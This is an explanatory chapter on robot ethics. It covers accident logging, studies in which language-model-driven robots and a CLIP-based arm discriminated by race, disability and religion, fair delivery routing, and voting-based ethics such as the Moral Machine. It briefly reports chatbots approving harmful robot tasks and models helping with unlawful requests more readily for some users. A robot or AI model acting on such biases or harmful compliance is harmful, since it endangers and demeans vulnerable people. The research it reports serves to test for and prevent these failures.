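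Reporting duties for other robots depend on how the law classifies them. Surgical robots are medical devices, so their makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the US Food and Drug Administration. In the agency's files for 2000 to 2013, researchers found 10,624 reports about robotic surgery, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, from more than 1.75 million procedures. They could use these figures to estimate how often things go wrong, which nobody can do for care robots.

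A care robot that is not a medical device is an ordinary consumer product in the United States. Its maker must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, but not about every time the robot fails to notice a person's fall. An employer must report a warehouse worker's death within eight hours, whether a humanoid robot or a forklift caused it. Neither rule requires the robot to log its decisions, though the European Union requires logging for some AI systems.

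It is also unclear who would investigate. Winfield and colleagues found no counterpart for social robots to Britain's air accident investigators, and doubted that the regulators for care homes and workplaces had the expertise. They proposed a team led by an independent investigator, with independent experts on robots, a manager from the place where the accident happened, and an engineer from the manufacturer. The team probably needs the engineer to explain log entries such as "0020". But the independent experts should receive the whole log directly, so that the team does not depend on the manufacturer for evidence, as the DMV depended on Cruise on 3 October.

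### Privacy, cost and self-incrimination

A recorder in someone's home could hold pictures of them undressed and recordings of their phone calls. The draft standard makes images and sound optional and has the recorder overwrite old data, but it covers only what the recorder stores and in what format, not who may read the log.

Keeping images only after an accident would help, but only if the robot detected the accident. Rose's robot did not detect her fall, and Cruise's car detected a collision but misjudged it. People such as a neighbour or paramedic should also be able to save the log, for example by pressing a button on the robot. The recorder could keep a day's data, encrypted so that the manufacturer cannot browse it, and delete the rest. That would still be an intrusion, and the woman should know about it before she accepts the robot.

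Cost is a weaker objection, at least for small robots. Each camera image in the draft's example takes up 307,200 bytes, so saving one every ten seconds needs about 2.7 gigabytes a day, which fits on a cheap memory card. The team also planned to give its software away. Investigations are more expensive because they take up several experts' time, so it would make sense to reserve full ones for serious harm and recurring near misses.

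The objection about self-incrimination is that companies will record less, and employees will say less, if prosecutors can use what they provide. For this reason, aviation generally uses information from a major accident investigation only to improve safety, and others may not use it to punish individuals or to sue. Winfield and colleagues take aviation as their model, but the original proposal also presents the recorder as essential to establishing accountability and responsibility. These aims conflict, because a log that nobody may use to hold the company to account can make robots safer for other people but doesn't tell the woman under the taxi who was responsible for her injuries.

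The law could reasonably treat people and machines differently. An engineer who admits a mistake in a safety interview could have some protection, because otherwise she may keep quiet and the mistake may stay in the software. The robot's log does not need the same protection, because a court's access to the log does not itself change what the robot records. The company might choose to record less, however, which is a good reason for the law to specify a minimum. In the United States, a company cannot withhold records by claiming that they would incriminate it, because that constitutional privilege belongs to individuals. Protection for honest mistakes should not extend to a report that leaves out the dragging.

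## Tests for discrimination in robots run by language models

A complete log can explain a robot's individual actions, but it rarely reveals discrimination, which shows only when the robot faces the same decision about different people. Researchers can test for discrimination before anyone meets the robot by keeping the task fixed and changing the person. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) did this with large language models, which some designers use to choose a robot's actions, in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. The final version appeared in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2025, with Hundt listed before Azeem.

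### Changing the person in the prompt

The discrimination tests covered GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, both far weaker than the models of 2026. GPT-3.5 (version text-davinci-003) ran on OpenAI's servers, and many robotics papers had used it. Mistral 7B was small enough for anyone to run on their own computer.

The researchers followed SayCan, an existing method for controlling a robot with a language model. The designer describes the situation in a sentence and lists the available actions. The model computes how probable each action is as the next words of the text, and the robot takes the most probable one. SayCan also weighs the robot's chance of succeeding at each action, but the researchers assumed that this chance was the same for all of them.

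One prompt described an office-cleaning robot that predicted whether a room was clean, acceptable or dirty from a description of its occupier. The researchers varied the description using nine terms for gender, twelve for ethnicity and seven for religion, as well as nationalities, disabilities and ages. In other prompts, the robot decided how far away to stand, what expression to display, how much to trust a workmate, how great a security risk someone posed, or how urgently to rescue them. In seven more tasks, it chose between two people. A model may favour whoever comes first in the sentence, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

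GPT-3.5 gave "dirty" a probability close to zero for most occupants. It gave at least 0.8 for a child, a teenager, a young person, a person with ADHD and a "gypsy" person, but not for a Romani person, although "gypsy" and "Romani" refer to the same group. Many Romani people consider "gypsy" a slur, and the model may have learned the word's connotations. A designer who tested only "Romani" would have missed the high probability for "gypsy".

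GPT-3.5 also assigned low trust to blind, mute and paralysed workmates. Mistral's results showed other prejudices. On average, it put the probability that a person was a high security risk at about 0.4, but at 0.7 or more if the person was Palestinian, Muslim or Middle-Eastern. It chose disgust as the expression for meeting an Iraqi, Christian, Muslim or Jewish person.

The table shows GPT-3.5's average preferences in the tasks with two people. A value near 1 means it almost always chose the first group, and a value near −1 means it almost always chose the second.

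| Whom the robot chooses | Non-disabled over disabled | Men over women |
|---|---:|---:|
| To carry a heavy box | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| To cook dinner | 0.67 | −0.11 |
| To do the laundry | 0.66 | −0.42 |
| To serve coffee at a meeting | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| To take notes at a meeting | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| To help with luggage in a hotel | −0.97 | −0.43 |

Most hotels would probably want a robot to help disabled guests with their luggage first. But GPT-3.5 also avoided asking disabled people to cook, almost regardless of whether their disability was relevant to cooking. According to the paper's text, the model preferred women for serving coffee, but these figures show a mild preference for men.

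Mistral mostly chose the less powerful group, whatever the job. On average, it even chose other age groups, including children and the elderly, over an "adult" to carry the heavy box. This looks more like a weak model responding to unusual words than a considered prejudice, but a child given the box could be hurt in either case.

Azeem and colleagues also calculated how evenly each model spread its harmful outputs across groups of people. A score of 100 per cent means that the model spread them equally. Mistral scored at least 61 per cent on every combination of task and characteristic, while GPT-3.5 scored 20 per cent or less on several. However, a model that rated everybody a high security risk would also score 100 per cent. GPT-3.5 rarely rated anyone a high risk, so small differences between very low probabilities could lower its score.

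Combining characteristics sometimes made the results worse. Mistral assigned a probability of about 0.2 to a white autistic man having a dirty room and about 0.5 to a Black autistic man having one, so a test of disability alone would have understated the problem.

In a separate safety test, the researchers gave four chatbots from December 2023 a list of harmful and harmless tasks for a robot. Every chatbot rated at least one harmful task as acceptable, and they were better at rejecting harmful tasks when the instruction named the harm than when it only described it. Later benchmarks such as ASIMOV test this kind of safety more fully.

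### A robot arm that chose between faces

Azeem and colleagues tested the instructions that language models generate for robots. Hundt, Agnew and colleagues had already tested a complete control system in simulation in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022). The system, CLIPort, moves a robot arm in response to commands such as "pack the yellow block in the brown box". It relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions.

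The researchers put two blocks in front of the arm and covered each with a passport-style photograph. The photographs came from a database of 597 people who had classified their own race and sex. The arm then received one of 62 commands, which asked for the "doctor block", the "criminal block", the "homemaker block" and so on. It could make up to three moves per trial, and the researchers ran 1.3 million trials.

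Across all commands, the arm put about 50 per cent of the blocks with men's faces in the box and about 40 per cent of those with women's. The widest gap, 11.7 percentage points, was between Asian men and Black women. When the command was for a "criminal", the arm chose Black men about 10 per cent more often than when it was for a "person". "Janitor" had a similar effect for Latino men, and "doctor" made the arm less likely to choose women of every group.

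The results for particular words are better evidence of stereotyping than the overall averages. The averages mix commands for a doctor, where being left out of the box is a disadvantage, with commands for a criminal, where it is not. The researchers counted any statistically significant difference as a "malignant stereotype". They found one in 27 of the 28 pairs of groups, but with 1.3 million trials even a difference of less than one percentage point can be significant.

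The arm should not have chosen anyone, because a photograph of a face doesn't show whether the person is a doctor or a criminal. It acted anyway because the system has no separate step for checking whether a command makes sense. CLIP turns the command into a list of numbers, and CLIPort combines these with the camera image to predict where to grasp and where to release. CLIPort learned to do this by imitating demonstrations of tasks such as packing a named object. When nothing on the table fits the command, some spot can still match it better than the others, and the arm goes there.

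The arm put nothing in the box in 33 per cent of trials, which Hundt and colleagues count as successful refusals. These probably weren't refusals in the ordinary sense, since the researchers knew of no method that could reject such a command outright. They point out that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would have scored 100 per cent. Such a robot is useless, but the comparison is fair for these commands because engineers normally judge a packing robot by how often it packs something.

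### Unfair routes without a biased model

A robot can also treat people unequally even when its software contains no prejudice and no personal data. *Fair navigation planning* (Brandão, 2020) simulated a drone that searches for disaster victims in Oxford, using census data to find densely populated areas. If the drone thoroughly searches the crowded streets around a base in the centre, it finds many people, but most are young, because students live there and older people live further out.

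The same thing can happen with deliveries. Suppose a robot delivers orders to 100 customers in three districts on a single trip. Sixty live in Centre, 30 in Mill and 10 in Hill, where most residents are over 70. Centre is 5 minutes from the depot, and every road from the depot passes through it. Mill is 15 minutes from Centre, Hill is 10 minutes from Centre, and the road between Mill and Hill takes 20 minutes. Stops take no time. The table shows each district's wait in minutes on three of the six possible routes.

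| Route | Centre | Mill | Hill | Average per customer | Longest wait | Gap between longest and shortest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Centre, Mill, Hill | 5 | 20 | 40 | 13 | 40 | 35 |
| Centre, Hill, Mill | 5 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 30 |
| Hill, Centre, Mill | 15 + 10 = 25 | 40 | 15 | 28.5 | 40 | 25 |

A robot that minimises the average wait takes the first route, and customers in Hill wait eight times as long as those in Centre. Going to Hill before Mill would save 10 customers 25 minutes each, or 250 minutes in total, but would add 15 minutes to the wait of 30 others, or 450 minutes. The calculation doesn't include anyone's age, but older people wait longest because they live in a small district.

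One fairness rule, which Brandão calls Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, is to do as well as possible for whoever is worst off. Under this rule the robot takes the second route, because it makes the longest wait as short as possible. The average wait rises by only two minutes. People in Mill could still complain that 30 of them now wait longer for the sake of 10 people in Hill.

Another rule is to make the waits as equal as possible, which leads to the third route. The robot drives through Centre without stopping, serves Hill and comes back. The same route in reverse makes the waits just as equal but has a longer average wait. Compared with the second route, Hill gets its deliveries no sooner, while Centre waits 20 minutes longer and Mill waits 5 minutes longer. The waits are more equal only because some people are worse off and nobody is better off, which is a good reason to reject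 this rule here.

Brandão found a case of this problem in the Oxford simulation. Requiring the drone to find equal numbers of men and women could leave both sexes less likely to be found than aiming for the city's actual proportions. Reducing the bias towards young people also meant that the drone found fewer people overall, because older residents live further apart. None of the planner's routes matched the city's age distribution exactly. Brandão proposes showing emergency planners the range of possible routes, with the number of people found and the unfairness of each, so that they choose openly.

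### Results from newer models

The findings of the 2022 and 2024 studies apply to models from that time. OpenAI has withdrawn access to the GPT-3.5 version that Azeem and colleagues used, so nobody can repeat that half of the discrimination tests. Research from 2025 and 2026 has found bias in newer models too, but mostly with different tests, so we can't use it to measure how much the models have improved.

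Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, tested five vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, for bias by gender, race, age and skin tone. The least biased model scored 98 on a measure where 0 would mean no bias. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) comes closest to robotics, with a vision-language model that picks a robot's route from a set of candidates. The request can include personal details, such as "Tom, 25 years old, Asian" or "Mary, 55 years old, American", and the paper reports that the model's choices were biased. However, comparing only Tom and Mary could not identify the cause, because they differ in age, sex and origin.

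Models that reason step by step before answering still discriminate. *Large language models' complicit responses to illicit instructions across socio-legal contexts* found that how readily models helped with unlawful requests varied with the user's stated identity. The models' written reasoning contained stereotypes about how warm or competent different groups are, and these stereotypes were systematically related to their responses. A robot might therefore be more likely to follow a dangerous instruction from one user than the same instruction from another.

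### Objections, and the case for testing before deployment

The most obvious objection is that the prompts are artificial. Few hotels would tell a luggage robot a guest's religion, and the models had to choose from a fixed list with no option to say that the information was irrelevant. Most of the robot prompts also had only one wording, and Malik and colleagues found that measuring bias reliably requires asking a question in several ways. The exact probabilities may therefore depend on the phrasing.

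Azeem and colleagues reply that personal details can reach a robot in ordinary use. A manager might ask it to take the order of "the Chinese customer". Someone might mention a disability in conversation, or the designer might add software that guesses age or ethnicity from a camera image. Some robotics researchers deliberately adapt a robot's behaviour to the user's nationality. These examples show that the inputs are realistic, but not how often they would change what a real robot does.

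Neither study put a robot among people. In a finished product, other software might block a bad choice or add errors of its own. But bias in a component can have physical effects. A robot might hit people it fails to recognise. Brandão, Mansouri and Magnusson (2022), in *Responsible Robotics*, also describe work showing that robots that learn to move by copying people may come too close to some groups or make them wait longer.

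People also disagree about what fairness requires. GPT-3.5 gave low rescue priority to white and able-bodied people, among others. Azeem and colleagues consider this mostly positive, because disabled people and ethnic minorities are often more vulnerable in disasters. But a rescue robot should prioritise people by the danger they are in, and a white man trapped under a collapsed building may be in more danger than a neighbour who walked out unhurt. *From Learning to Relearning* (2021) argues that fairness depends on context, place and culture, and members of the public differ in how much weight they give fairness. These disagreements make some results debatable, but it is hard to think of a definition of fairness under which a robot should look disgusted when it meets a Muslim or a Christian.

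Both studies recommend testing robots before deployment and halting a project after a single serious failure until the cause is found and corrected. They compare this with aviation, where an aircraft stays on the ground if a critical part fails in early tests. They also caution that passing the tests does not prove a robot is safe. In King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), Azeem says the standards for AI that directs robots around vulnerable people should be "at least as high as those for a new medical device". The announcement calls for independent certification.

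Independent testing matters because each company can leave the problem to another. Azeem and colleagues cite research in which AI model developers and application makers each expected the other to deal with fairness. In Tempe, the engineers, the operator and the state relied on one another in much the same way.

Disqualifying a model for a single failure would probably exclude every general-purpose model, since someone can usually find a prompt that makes it fail. The researchers therefore suggest approving robots for particular tasks and settings. A certifier could check a robot that only carries guests' luggage far more thoroughly than one that accepts any spoken command, and the luggage robot's maker could keep guests' religion and ethnicity out of the prompt.

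That precaution would not help the customers in Hill, because the route planner never knew their ages. The company needs to know where older people live to notice that they wait longest, and Brandão acknowledges that collecting such data creates a risk to privacy. Census totals for each district would be enough for a simulation before the robot's first delivery, and the robot would not need to know anyone's age.

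## The Moral Machine: can a robot's values be put to a vote?

Census data could show the delivery company that customers in Hill wait longest, but not whether it should make people in Mill wait longer to shorten those waits. The company could put that question to a vote. Researchers led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did something similar on a huge scale with a rarer and grimmer question, whom a driverless car should kill if it cannot save everyone.

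### What millions of people chose

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results from a website that opened in June 2016. The site showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed and asked what the car should do. In one scenario, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked on the outcome they found preferable, and each session had 13 scenarios.

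Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat. Twelve scenarios in each session tested particular comparisons: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against unfit, and high status against low. The software also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

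By December 2017, 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million decisions on the Moral Machine. They most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so people saved the young in about three out of four scenarios that set the two against each other. They had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. Among individual characters, criminals ranked below dogs. It mattered little whether the car had to swerve or whether the victims were passengers.

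The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters.

| Cluster | Typical members | Distinctive preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Between the other two on age and status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, women, fit people and people of high status; weaker preference for humans over pets |

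People in countries with greater economic inequality were more inclined to spare high-status characters. People in richer countries with stronger institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. A car that followed national votes would therefore have given Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing illegally, less protection in some countries than in others.

The voters did not represent the world's population. Among those who gave their details, only 27 per cent were women, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population by sex, age, income and education, nearly all the effects kept their direction and order. This suggests that those four characteristics did not distort the American results much, but reweighting by them cannot correct for other differences between people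 who play such a game and people who don't.

### From answers to decisions

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) turned an earlier batch of this data into a procedure that a car could follow. The batch contained 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of options. A list of 23 numbers, *x*, describes each option, including how many of each character it involves and whether they are crossing legally.
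2. Learn a set of 23 weights, β, for each voter, which represents how much each of those numbers matters to that voter.
3. Average the weights of all the voters.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, use the average weights to score every available option, and choose the one with the highest score.

The second step assumes that voter *i* gets the following utility from option *x*:

Uᵢ(x) = βᵢ · x + ε

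Here βᵢ · x is the sum of the numbers in *x*, each multiplied by its weight. The random term ε, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ½, allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the voter chooses *x* over another option *z* is then Φ(βᵢ · (x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The software searches for the weights that make the voter's answers most probable.

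Suppose a voter's weights are 0.4 for each person saved and an extra 0.5 for each child. Saving three adults scores 1.2, and saving one adult and one child scores 1.3. The difference is 0.1, so the model gives her a 54 per cent chance of saving the adult and the child.

The procedure averages the 1.3 million models in advance because a car without brakes has no time to run them all. Noothigattu and colleagues intend it only for dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and that the law does not settle.

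They also proved that, with a single combined model, most common voting rules give the same winner, the option with the highest score. One such rule is the Borda count, in which each voter ranks the options and gives 0 points to the last, 1 to the next and so on. To measure how much the averaging distorts the result, they compared the combined model with a Borda count over a sample of the individual models. The two methods produced the same winner in 98.2 per cent of test dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten.

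These figures show that the combined model is close to the individual models, but they don't measure how well the individual models represent the people. The researchers could not test that on the real data. The average voter had answered about 14 questions, too few to determine 23 weights. Simulations with only ten weights identified the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 answers per voter, and 92.4 per cent of the time with 100. The researchers expect many errors in individual models to cancel out in the average.

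### When the method of combining votes changes the result

The methods can give different results when voters disagree more. Suppose again that a delivery robot's cost is its delay in seconds plus a penalty *w* for every close pass. The robot can squeeze between two walkers (2 seconds, two close passes), wait (8 seconds), make a detour (20 seconds) or turn back and use another street (25 seconds). Three residents vote on *w*. Utility is the negative of the cost, so everyone prefers the lowest cost.

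| Voter | *w* | Squeeze through | Wait | Detour | Turn back |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A customer | 1 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| A jogger | 2 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| A woman with a cane | 12 | 26 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| Average weights | 5 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 25 |

In a majority vote, squeezing through beats waiting by two to one. If the robot averages the weights, it waits. Waiting also wins a Borda count over all four options, by 7 points to 6, because the woman ranks squeezing through last. But if the residents rank only squeezing and waiting, squeezing wins the Borda count by 2 points to 1. Including the detour and the turn back therefore changes the result, although neither is anyone's first choice. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that their combined model avoids this inconsistency. In the example, averaging selects waiting whether there are two options or four.

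Averaging lets the strength of a preference count, and the woman has good reason for her strong preference, since a robot that brushes past could knock her over. But averaging also rewards exaggeration. If her true *w* were 5, the average would be about 2.7, the cost of squeezing through would be about 7.3, and the robot would squeeze through. She could make it wait by answering as if her *w* were 12. In a majority vote between two options, she would gain nothing by exaggerating. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which analyses voting rules for this kind of procedure, leaves open how to stop people from lying about their preferences or voting several times, both of which would be hard to prevent on a public website.

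Averaging can also shut out a minority. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) scales every voter's weights to the same overall size, so that larger numbers don't give anyone more influence. If 60 per cent of voters then have one set of weights and 40 per cent have exactly the opposite set, the average favours the majority, and the minority loses every decision the robot makes with it.

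The proposed alternative is the angular mean, which treats each set of weights as a direction and finds the compromise with the smallest sum of squared angles to all the voters. If the two groups are almost exactly opposed, the compromise lies about 72 degrees from the majority and 108 degrees from the minority. If the options vary evenly in all directions, two sets of weights prefer the same option in a random pair with probability 1 − angle/180. The compromise therefore agrees with the majority about 60 per cent of the time and with the minority about 40 per cent.

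Voters in the Moral Machine data and two other sources agreed enough for every method to give each group its proportional share. The angular mean outperformed ordinary averaging only after Baharav and colleagues selected voters who disagreed more. Proportional shares are also not always desirable. If 40 per cent of residents wanted robots to stop giving way to people sleeping rough, it would be wrong for the robots to fail to give way in 40 per cent of encounters.

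### Voters who know the problem

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) used similar mathematics with people who knew the decisions at first hand. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose dispatchers match surplus food from shops and caterers with organisations such as food pantries, and whose volunteers deliver it. The service involves no robots, but its dispatchers face the same conflict as a delivery robot's route planner, because the shortest trips do not always go to the people in greatest need. A fifth of the recipient organisations had been getting 70 per cent of the donations.

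The 23 participants were the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organisations. The researchers asked them to choose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in eight factors, including travel time, poverty in the neighbourhood and the time since the last donation. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions in the first session, and 13 later answered another 50 to 100. Software built a model of each person's views from these answers. Participants could also write their own rules by giving a score to each factor.

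The 15 people who completed every session then compared their two models. A researcher showed them where the models disagreed with each other or with the participants' answers to 50 new questions. Ten people preferred the learned model, and five preferred the rules they had written. For the 14 people with test results, the learned models predicted an average of 83 per cent of their answers, and the written rules predicted 78 per cent.

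In *WeBuildAI*, one man chose his own rules over the learned model, even though his rules predicted only 76 per cent of his answers and the model predicted 90 per cent. He thought policy should rest on principles instead of case-by-case decisions. A volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. Visitors to the Moral Machine could also correct a summary of what had mattered in their choices, but Awad and colleagues did not analyse those corrections.

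For every donation, each person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one participant thought that some groups should have more influence than others. On average they gave the staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. The staff have the best overview of the service, but this weighting also gives nearly half the power to the organisation that the vote is supposed to guide. The people who eat the food had no vote and were represented only by employees of the recipient organisations. Lee and colleagues also concede that almost all their participants were white.

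When the researchers ran the finished algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, giving more to recipients in greater need without lengthening journeys. Participants trusted the algorithm, considered it fair and became more sympathetic towards the charity. The evidence about fairness comes from interviews with people who had helped to build the algorithm and may have judged it generously. The evidence about allocation is stronger, although a test on past donations cannot show whether volunteers would accept the new trips.

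The algorithm showed the dispatcher 12 recommended recipients, with their Borda scores and how each group had ranked them, and the dispatcher made the final choice. This is slower than full automation, but it lets a person correct a poor recommendation before a volunteer sets off.

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) reuses the models of 18 of these participants to examine how an organisation might combine people's interests. It uses a family of formulas with one adjustable number, *p*. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and when *p* is a large negative number, the result depends almost entirely on whoever is worst off. In simulations, software could estimate *p* from examples, and its estimates improved with more examples and less noise. An organisation could use such a method to find out how much weight its past decisions gave to the people who did worst.

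### What the German ethics commission ruled out

Awad and colleagues compare the Moral Machine results with rules for the same kind of accident, published in 2017 by an official German ethics commission on automated driving. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as most voters did. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save more, though voters strongly supported doing so. It also forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age, so the car may not prefer a child to a pensioner. That contradicts voters' preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the experiment.

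The rule against considering age or status protects people whom a vote might not. The car must treat a homeless man's life and an executive's the same, even if most voters would not. The rule is also easier to check than a set of learned weights, because a certifier can look at whether the software uses age or status at all.

Designers can combine a prohibition with a vote by removing the forbidden features before anyone votes. Lee and colleagues did something like this by leaving out recipients' addresses and types of organisation, which might have revealed people's race, sex or age and prompted biased answers. Noothigattu and colleagues kept sex and profession in their model but admit that this is contentious. They consider it most important to add ethical or legal principles to the procedure, so that the vote decides only what the principles leave open.

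Awad and colleagues warn that officials who give children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices children. Still, a car can protect children without ranking their lives above other people's, for example by driving slowly near schools.

### Objections to voting

Most voters would spare an executive over a homeless person, but this preference does not justify the choice or show that the executive's life is worth more. Voters clicked on an option without giving reasons, so nobody had to defend a choice to the people it would harm. Lima and Cha warn that treating mathematical models of moral judgements as objective truths may disregard their social and cultural background and reinforce discrimination.

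Noothigattu and colleagues note that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without settling them. They argue that if nobody can supply the correct principles, a car can use an approximation that society agrees on. They also cite the idea that combining many people's views may cancel out individual moral mistakes. This works for mistakes that differ from person to person, such as a careless click, but not for a prejudice that most voters share, because averaging does not weaken it.

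The finding about inequality makes this a practical worry, because if people in unequal countries value high-status lives more, a car that follows their votes puts already disadvantaged poor people at greater physical risk. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, but they do not claim to have established the cause. If inequality does shape those preferences, the votes partly reflect an injustice that a fair robot should avoid repeating.

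The dilemmas are also unrealistic, because voters on the website knew exactly who everyone was and who would die. Uber's car never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, let alone by age or occupation. The Cruise taxi faced no dilemma either, and no set of moral weights would have corrected its mistake about the collision.

Awad and colleagues concede that the certainty in their scenarios is technologically unrealistic, but reply that society has to agree in advance on what cars should do in such dilemmas, however rare. That reply is reasonable but limited, because an answer about certain deaths is a poor guide to the small risks that a car distributes all day. Far more people have a stake in how much room the car should leave a cyclist and how long its passengers should wait as a result.

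The answers may also be out of date. People gave them before driverless cars were common, and Awad and colleagues expected that opinions might change once such cars had killed identifiable people. Residents of Tempe and San Francisco can now base their opinions on real crashes in their cities.

### Public views as evidence, and society in the loop

Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word, and they hoped the experiment would prompt governments to organise inclusive public consultations. Their reason for asking the public is partly practical. If people reject the principles in a car's software, they may refuse to buy the car or tolerate it on the road, and any safety it offers will be lost.

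This reply answers the objection about justification, since public opinion can be evidence without settling the question. A regulator can use a strong preference for saving children to identify what needs explaining. But the reply fits the voting procedure less well. If a car selects the option with the highest average score, public opinion dictates its choice unless legal or ethical limits have narrowed the options first.

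*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) proposes a broader role for the public. It builds on "human-in-the-loop" systems, in which a person watches a machine, corrects its mistakes and answers for the harm it does. This suits tasks with an undisputed goal, such as landing an aircraft safely, but one operator cannot decide for society how millions of cars should divide risk between passengers and pedestrians. A society-in-the-loop system therefore adds a social contract, an agreement among everyone affected about which values take priority and who receives the benefits and bears the burdens.

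Rahwan compares this with a speed limit. A limit of zero would prevent every crash but make cars useless, so regulators look for a balance that the public accepts and adjust it as they learn. With driverless cars the balance is harder to see, because it may depend on many small design choices and can shift as the software learns. Manufacturers also have a reason to favour passengers over pedestrians, because passengers pay for the cars.

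A city could apply the idea to delivery robots. It would first rule out any distinction between kinds of pedestrian, and residents would then help to set *w*. The city would count how often robots pass too close, publish the results and revise the penalty if people were still being frightened or hurt. It could withdraw the permit of any operator that ignored the agreed limit. The Moral Machine covers only the first part, in which people state their preferences. Without the measurements and the power to withdraw permits, operators could ignore the vote without consequence.

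Lima and Cha doubt that companies can run such a process themselves, because companies have an incentive to ignore public input. They suggest that universities and public bodies take the lead. In their model, philosophers raise questions that surveys can test, then use the answers to develop their theories. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues add that the public values built into robots should take account of minorities' interests, which a simple vote count does not guarantee.

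People also need to see that taking part makes a difference. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the food-donation project as evidence that participation can align software with local values, but warns that people tire of consultations that change nothing. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that people who contribute components to a shared AI system could govern it with the food project's method. Each contributed model would rank the options, and a Borda count would combine the rankings. The researchers did not try this, and they assembled and ran their test systems themselves.

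## Asking the people who would live with social robots

Visitors to the Moral Machine could choose only between the outcomes on the screen. They could not reply that the car should have been going more slowly, or ask who owned it. Interviews, workshops and open-ended exhibits allow such responses, and researchers have used them to find out what people think of social robots, which talk to people and share their homes, schools and workplaces.

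Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Who Owns the Robot?*, asked 22 people about robots that coach people's wellbeing, for example by leading exercises from positive psychology. They recruited participants from three communities that they considered under-represented in robotics, all at events at the University of Cambridge. Six were members of the public at a science festival. Each did a short exercise with either QTrobot or Misty II, followed by an interview of about ten minutes. QTrobot is 90 centimetres tall and resembles a child, while Misty II is smaller and toy-like. Another 12 participants were attending a conference for women in computer science, and four were academics interested in the history and philosophy of science. Those two groups watched a video of someone using QTrobot and held workshop discussions of about 40 minutes.

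Everyone also filled in a worksheet on six issues: physical safety, data security, transparency, equality, emotions, and how the robot might enforce behaviour. The researchers took notes but made no recordings, so that people could speak freely. They sorted the answers into themes and arrived at four questions, which they want makers to answer before anyone uses a robot:

1. How safe is the robot, and what evidence is there for that?
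2. Whom is it meant to serve, and who took part in designing it?
3. Who owns the machine and the information it collects?
4. Why use a robot for this at all?

### Abilities, makers and owners

Participants wanted the robot to be frank about its abilities. One academic wanted it to explain what it was, how it worked, what it could and could not offer, and what the risks were. A woman at the conference blamed films such as *WALL-E* for unrealistic ideas of what a robot can feel. Axelsson and colleagues suggest a list of frequently asked questions that the robot can answer aloud.

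People worried more about emotional harm than about physical injury, and some of their wishes conflicted. One person thought it would be odd to have to explain yourself again to a robot that had supported you, while another wanted the robot's memory deleted after every session. A designer could let each user decide what the robot remembers, but only after learning that users want different things.

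Most questions about the makers concerned whom they had in mind. A festival visitor asked why the robots were always white. A conference participant feared that a robot would treat every user as a white Westerner and give other people inappropriate advice. Another said that unless the robot's conversation suited everyone, "it can only talk about yoga and green juice". Participants also asked whom the makers had consulted, and how they had and had not trained the robot.

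When discussing who might own a wellbeing robot, the academics said they would not use one if their employer could see the data. They imagined an employer requiring staff to use the robot, which would force people to "perform a type of wellness" and help to silence complaints. Participants thought a healthcare provider might be different. The same robot running the same software could therefore be acceptable in a clinic and unacceptable in an office, and testing the robot alone would not reveal this.

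The worksheet had no question about the organisation that provides the robot. Participants pointed out this gap while discussing offices, and the researchers widened their analysis beyond the original six issues. A survey restricted to those issues could easily have missed the objection.

### Four dilemmas in Karlsruhe

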